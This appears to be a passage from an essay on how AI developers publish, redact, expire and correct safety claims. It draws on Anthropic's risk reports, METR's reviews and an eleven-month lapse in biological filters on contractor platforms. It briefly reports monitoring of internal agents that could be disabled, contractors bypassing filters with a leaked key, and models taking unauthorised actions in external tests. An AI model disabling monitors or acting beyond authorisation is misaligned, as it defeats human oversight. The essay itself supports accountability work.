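To apply the rule, a company can treat the announcement as the abstract and the system card as the paper. Before publication, someone who worked on the tests checks each sentence of the announcement against the results. "We want to stop every dangerous request" is acceptable because it states a goal, but "Our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests" is not if the tests covered only chemical weapons. The check relies on the company's honesty, just as NeurIPS relies on the honesty of researchers who fill in their own checklists.

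Few developers publish this much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and the average score was 41.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the latest fall comes from new indicators and newly included companies, but some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer discloses how much computing power and energy it used for training. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5.

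The finding most relevant to safety claims is that developers usually report testing their models for risks but give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model has learned to behave safely or has seen the questions before.

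The scores measure openness, not safety, and many of the indicators concern matters such as data and energy. The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably better than Anthropic and five others, for which the researchers had to collect the information themselves. A low score is therefore a reason to ask a company for its evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is bad.

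### Good reasons to withhold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to redact its risk reports for reasons including legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy.

Public safety is the easiest reason for withholding evidence to defend, and the cuts can often be small. Some of the data Anthropic shared with partners about how people use Claude described misuse. The company kept nearly all the descriptions of what people had attempted, removed only those of how they got around its safeguards, and gave a brief reason for each removal. Readers could still learn what kinds of misuse occur, which is what most of them need.

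Security can require larger cuts. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its monitoring of internal AI agents can be disabled in simple ways. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic described these only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. The second concern rarely arises outside AI, because most other systems can't learn from what is published about their flaws.

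Protecting trade secrets is the reason for withholding evidence that companies can most easily abuse, because secrecy benefits the company whether or not it benefits anyone else. One test is whether the company would publish the same kind of information if it were flattering. If it advertises its model's gains on an internal benchmark, it can hardly call the model's failures on that benchmark a trade secret.

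The newest reason for withholding evidence is that publishing it would help rivals build powerful models faster. A company that believes AI is advancing too quickly to be safe may sincerely want to avoid this. It also profits from staying ahead, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive led it to withhold the evidence.

### How to mark a cut

Anthropic's policy commits it to disclosing every redaction in a public risk report and to trying to give a brief reason for each. California's SB 53 also allows redactions if the developer describes and justifies them. METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, though METR noted that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought that publishing the five passages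 would have had some downside for Anthropic without helping the public understand the risk much better, though it had a reservation about one of them.

In the August report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its models from theft and redacted caveats on six of them, without saying which six. This keeps a thief from using the report to pick the weakest control, but other readers can't fully rely on the description of any of the ten.

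A company can also withhold evidence without redacting any text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that section of Anthropic's February risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and the survey of 16 employees. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out. When a company summarizes private data, it should state what it left out and why, just as it should for a redaction.

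Readers also need to know whether the conclusion depends on the withheld material. After METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked about the redactions. METR's Lucas Sato listed them, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, and said that none had affected METR's conclusions or tone. With that assurance, a reader can treat the published version as nearly complete.

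The assurance is better still when it comes from someone who has seen the missing text and doesn't work for the company. In its sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons for its cuts, misuse and commercial sensitivity, and asked METR and an internal team to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance and accurately marked. Under the current policy, external reviewers must consider whether they agree with the stated reasons, whether the cuts strike a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any cut matters to a point on which they disagree with the company.

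Anthropic must arrange an external review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for one, though that review may be private. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the report is "significantly redacted". A report meets this definition if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right, which is decided by Anthropic's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board or the Trust. Under the policy, at least 200 employees must also receive the unredacted version, and they are expected to object if the public one is misleading.

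In October 2026, METR proposed terms for outside assessments in general. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that it wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced three tiers of access the next day:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
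| Second | More information | No approval needed. Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the cuts |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

The right to challenge redactions in public is valuable because it makes unreasonable redactions embarrassing, but it works only if evaluators use it. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of several companies, METR admitted that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public.

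### What Anthropic cut from METR's report

In METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which began under an older arrangement, the best evidence was also what competitors most wanted. METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they had data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees. They gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the public version appeared on 5 November.

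uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of part of METR's report, includes METR's summary of the redactions. The terms let Anthropic cut any information that wasn't already public. They also let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR did so, and added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

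The public version kept METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and the benchmark trend that supports it. It also kept informal Slack polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered those polls very weak evidence, but readers looking for a striking number will easily find it there. Redaction can distort a report even if every remaining sentence is true, because the weakest evidence is often the least sensitive.

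Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also cut the analysis of bottlenecks that might soon slow the acceleration, such as a shortage of data or computing power. METR had seen no convincing evidence that a significant bottleneck would take effect within 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the study and it wasn't confident in the result. Other researchers could have been especially useful here, but without the analysis they had nothing to check.

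According to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. Readers lose little by relying on a good summary when the evidence points clearly one way, but when two careful people could interpret it differently, a summary gives them only one interpretation. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

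Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called the decision a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

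McCandlish's argument is convincing for research methods, because publishing a technique that speeds up AI research would probably speed up every other laboratory. It is less convincing for measurements, since a competitor would learn much less from a rounded figure for how much of the acceleration came from one source than from the technique itself. The secrecy also made it harder to notice that Anthropic had expressed more confidence in its public risk report than in its private one that the speed-up was below a factor of two. McCandlish is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, so he helps decide whether its risk reports count as significantly redacted. Still, he gave his reasons and acknowledged the drawback, while many companies would have done neither.

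Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued that a trusted evaluator's verdict isn't enough. Cotra's reasons were that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. The main difference from accounting is that accountants largely agree on how to check an invoice, so investors can accept an auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice themselves. Researchers who study AI risk are still working out what to check, and they need the evidence to do it.

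There are ways to recover some of what the public lost. A second outside group could read the full report and publish its own estimate, which would show whether METR's reading was the only reasonable one. Anthropic could also commit to releasing the evidence after a year or two, when its competitors will probably have moved on to other methods. In the meantime, an accurate statement from the company would be:

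> METR estimates that our models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. We removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help competitors, so readers can't fully check this estimate.

### When a claim expires

Even a fully documented claim goes out of date, most obviously when a new version is released. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained it to block far fewer harmless requests. The false alarm rate measured at launch then no longer applied. Anthropic checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests, but "generally" is too vague to establish whether it catches as much as the old one, so the launch detection rate was out of date too.

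A new use can have the same effect. If the company in the running example puts its chat filter into a coding tool, the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the filter handles requests hidden in computer code. A new attack can also quickly make the figure obsolete, even if neither the filter nor the product has changed.

Changes in traffic are easier to miss. Suppose the chat app becomes popular in Brazil and half of its messages are now in Portuguese. The March test covered only English, so its results no longer describe half of the filter's traffic. Or suppose the app attracts many more ordinary users, and the share of harmful requests falls from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000. The detection and false alarm rates stay the same, but the share of blocked requests that are harmful falls from one in 50 to about one in 250.

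Anthropic's policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months, each describing the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. A reader could therefore be relying on evidence up to seven months old. The August report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. By the end of October, the company had finished training two more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The policy requires a separate analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, but Anthropic decides whether a model meets that condition.

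A cut-off date shouldn't be an excuse for leaving out bad news. In late July, after the cut-off, the UK AI Security Institute ran tests in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. Anthropic took these tests into account when it raised its misalignment rating in August, although it could have left them for the next report.

A company can also change what a claim means by rewriting the definition behind it. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, its models may give such attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. The new definition is more specific and may be justified,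 but Mowshowitz worries that it covers only one way AI could help. When a company changes a threshold, it should report its next result under both versions, so that readers can tell whether a different result comes from the models or the wording.

The simplest precaution is to state in the claim when it expires. For the filter, the company could add: "This result is for version 4 on our chat app. We will test again by September, or sooner if we change the filter or learn of an attack it misses."

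### How to correct a claim

A useful correction gives the date, the old wording, the new wording and the cause of the mistake. It also identifies who may have relied on the old version, so that they know to reconsider. If the publisher replaces the text without a notice, people who saved or quoted the original won't know that it has changed.

Anthropic's documents on Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, show a reasonable but incomplete practice. The next day, Anthropic added a changelog to the system card. It had removed a quotation from a different model and corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of that group's report. Two days later it changed a companion document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), to "clarify" that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

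These entries are dated and were made promptly, and many companies would have made such changes silently. But "clarify" is too mild a word for the last one. A test of one component is much weaker evidence than a test of the whole system, and someone who read the document on 8 April could have trusted the monitoring too much. The entry doesn't give the old sentence or explain the mistake, though printing the old and new sentences side by side would have taken only three more lines.

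### Eleven months without biological filters

The most important correction so far concerns biological weapons filters. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on the human feedback platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. The Next Web explains that a flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. The same flag switched off the logging, so Anthropic received no record of what the filters would have caught.

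The absence of blocks on these platforms could have been a clue that no filter was working there. The first version of Anthropic's filters increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. At that rate, the platforms' 133 million exchanges would have produced about 500,000 mistaken blocks. Even a hundredth of that rate would have produced about 5,000. A channel that carries that much traffic and never triggers a block almost certainly has no working filter. Operators can look for this by comparing the number of messages their models answer on each channel with the number their filters check.

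Anthropic then searched the old conversations for misuse. It had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period, and Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the attack exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material with both peaceful and harmful uses.

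This is reassuring, but the company read only a sample of the conversations it most needed to read in full. It acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the contracting firms by applying to test the model's defences. Such a person's conversations would have been filed with the attack exercises and looked much like everyone else's. Even if all 30 transcripts that staff read were innocent, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been worrying, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 15 minutes each, one person could have read the other 348 in about two weeks. The search also depended on Sonnet 5's detection rate, because no one read the conversations it missed.

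Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, because most of the conversations were short and the company believes that making a biological weapon would take sustained help over weeks. Mowshowitz disagrees in part, because somebody stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. Both are more worried that the discovery suggests what Anthropic called "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

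In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low". In August it raised the February rating to "low", explaining that the original report had not considered the human feedback platforms. This was the right decision even though the search found no misuse, because a risk rating describes what could have happened given the safeguards in place, and this safeguard was missing for those 50,000 people.

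The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic fixed the problem in April but published the correction on 14 August, so readers relied on the wrong rating for about four more months. Its policy allows it to hold such news until the next risk report, and searching 133 million exchanges takes time. But the fix had already removed the main security reason for withholding the news. In April, the company could have attached a short notice to the February report, then added the search results later.

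The same platforms had a second failure in April. After an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key for models they weren't supposed to use. They could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. That is fast, but like OpenAI's 35 seconds, it excludes the time before anyone noticed the problem.

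By October, SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that works on biological security, was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio is in the first of Anthropic's three tiers, so it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. It would do better to grant the freedom to publish first, because a review that needs the company's approval isn't independent verification.

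The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A customer who compares companies by their admitted failures would therefore choose one that has admitted none, and may never have looked. Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. They could do that more easily with a short notice than with a passage deep in a 186-page report:

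> **Correction, 14 August 2026.** In February we rated the risk of our models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low". We now rate the risk at that time as "low". From May 2025 to April 2026, our biological filters did not run on our human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 contractors used, because an internal setting had switched off the filters and their logs. We had not considered these platforms when we made the February rating. We ask anyone who relied on that rating to use the new one.

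The notice should appear at the top of the February report as well as in the new one, because people will keep finding the old report through search engines and links.
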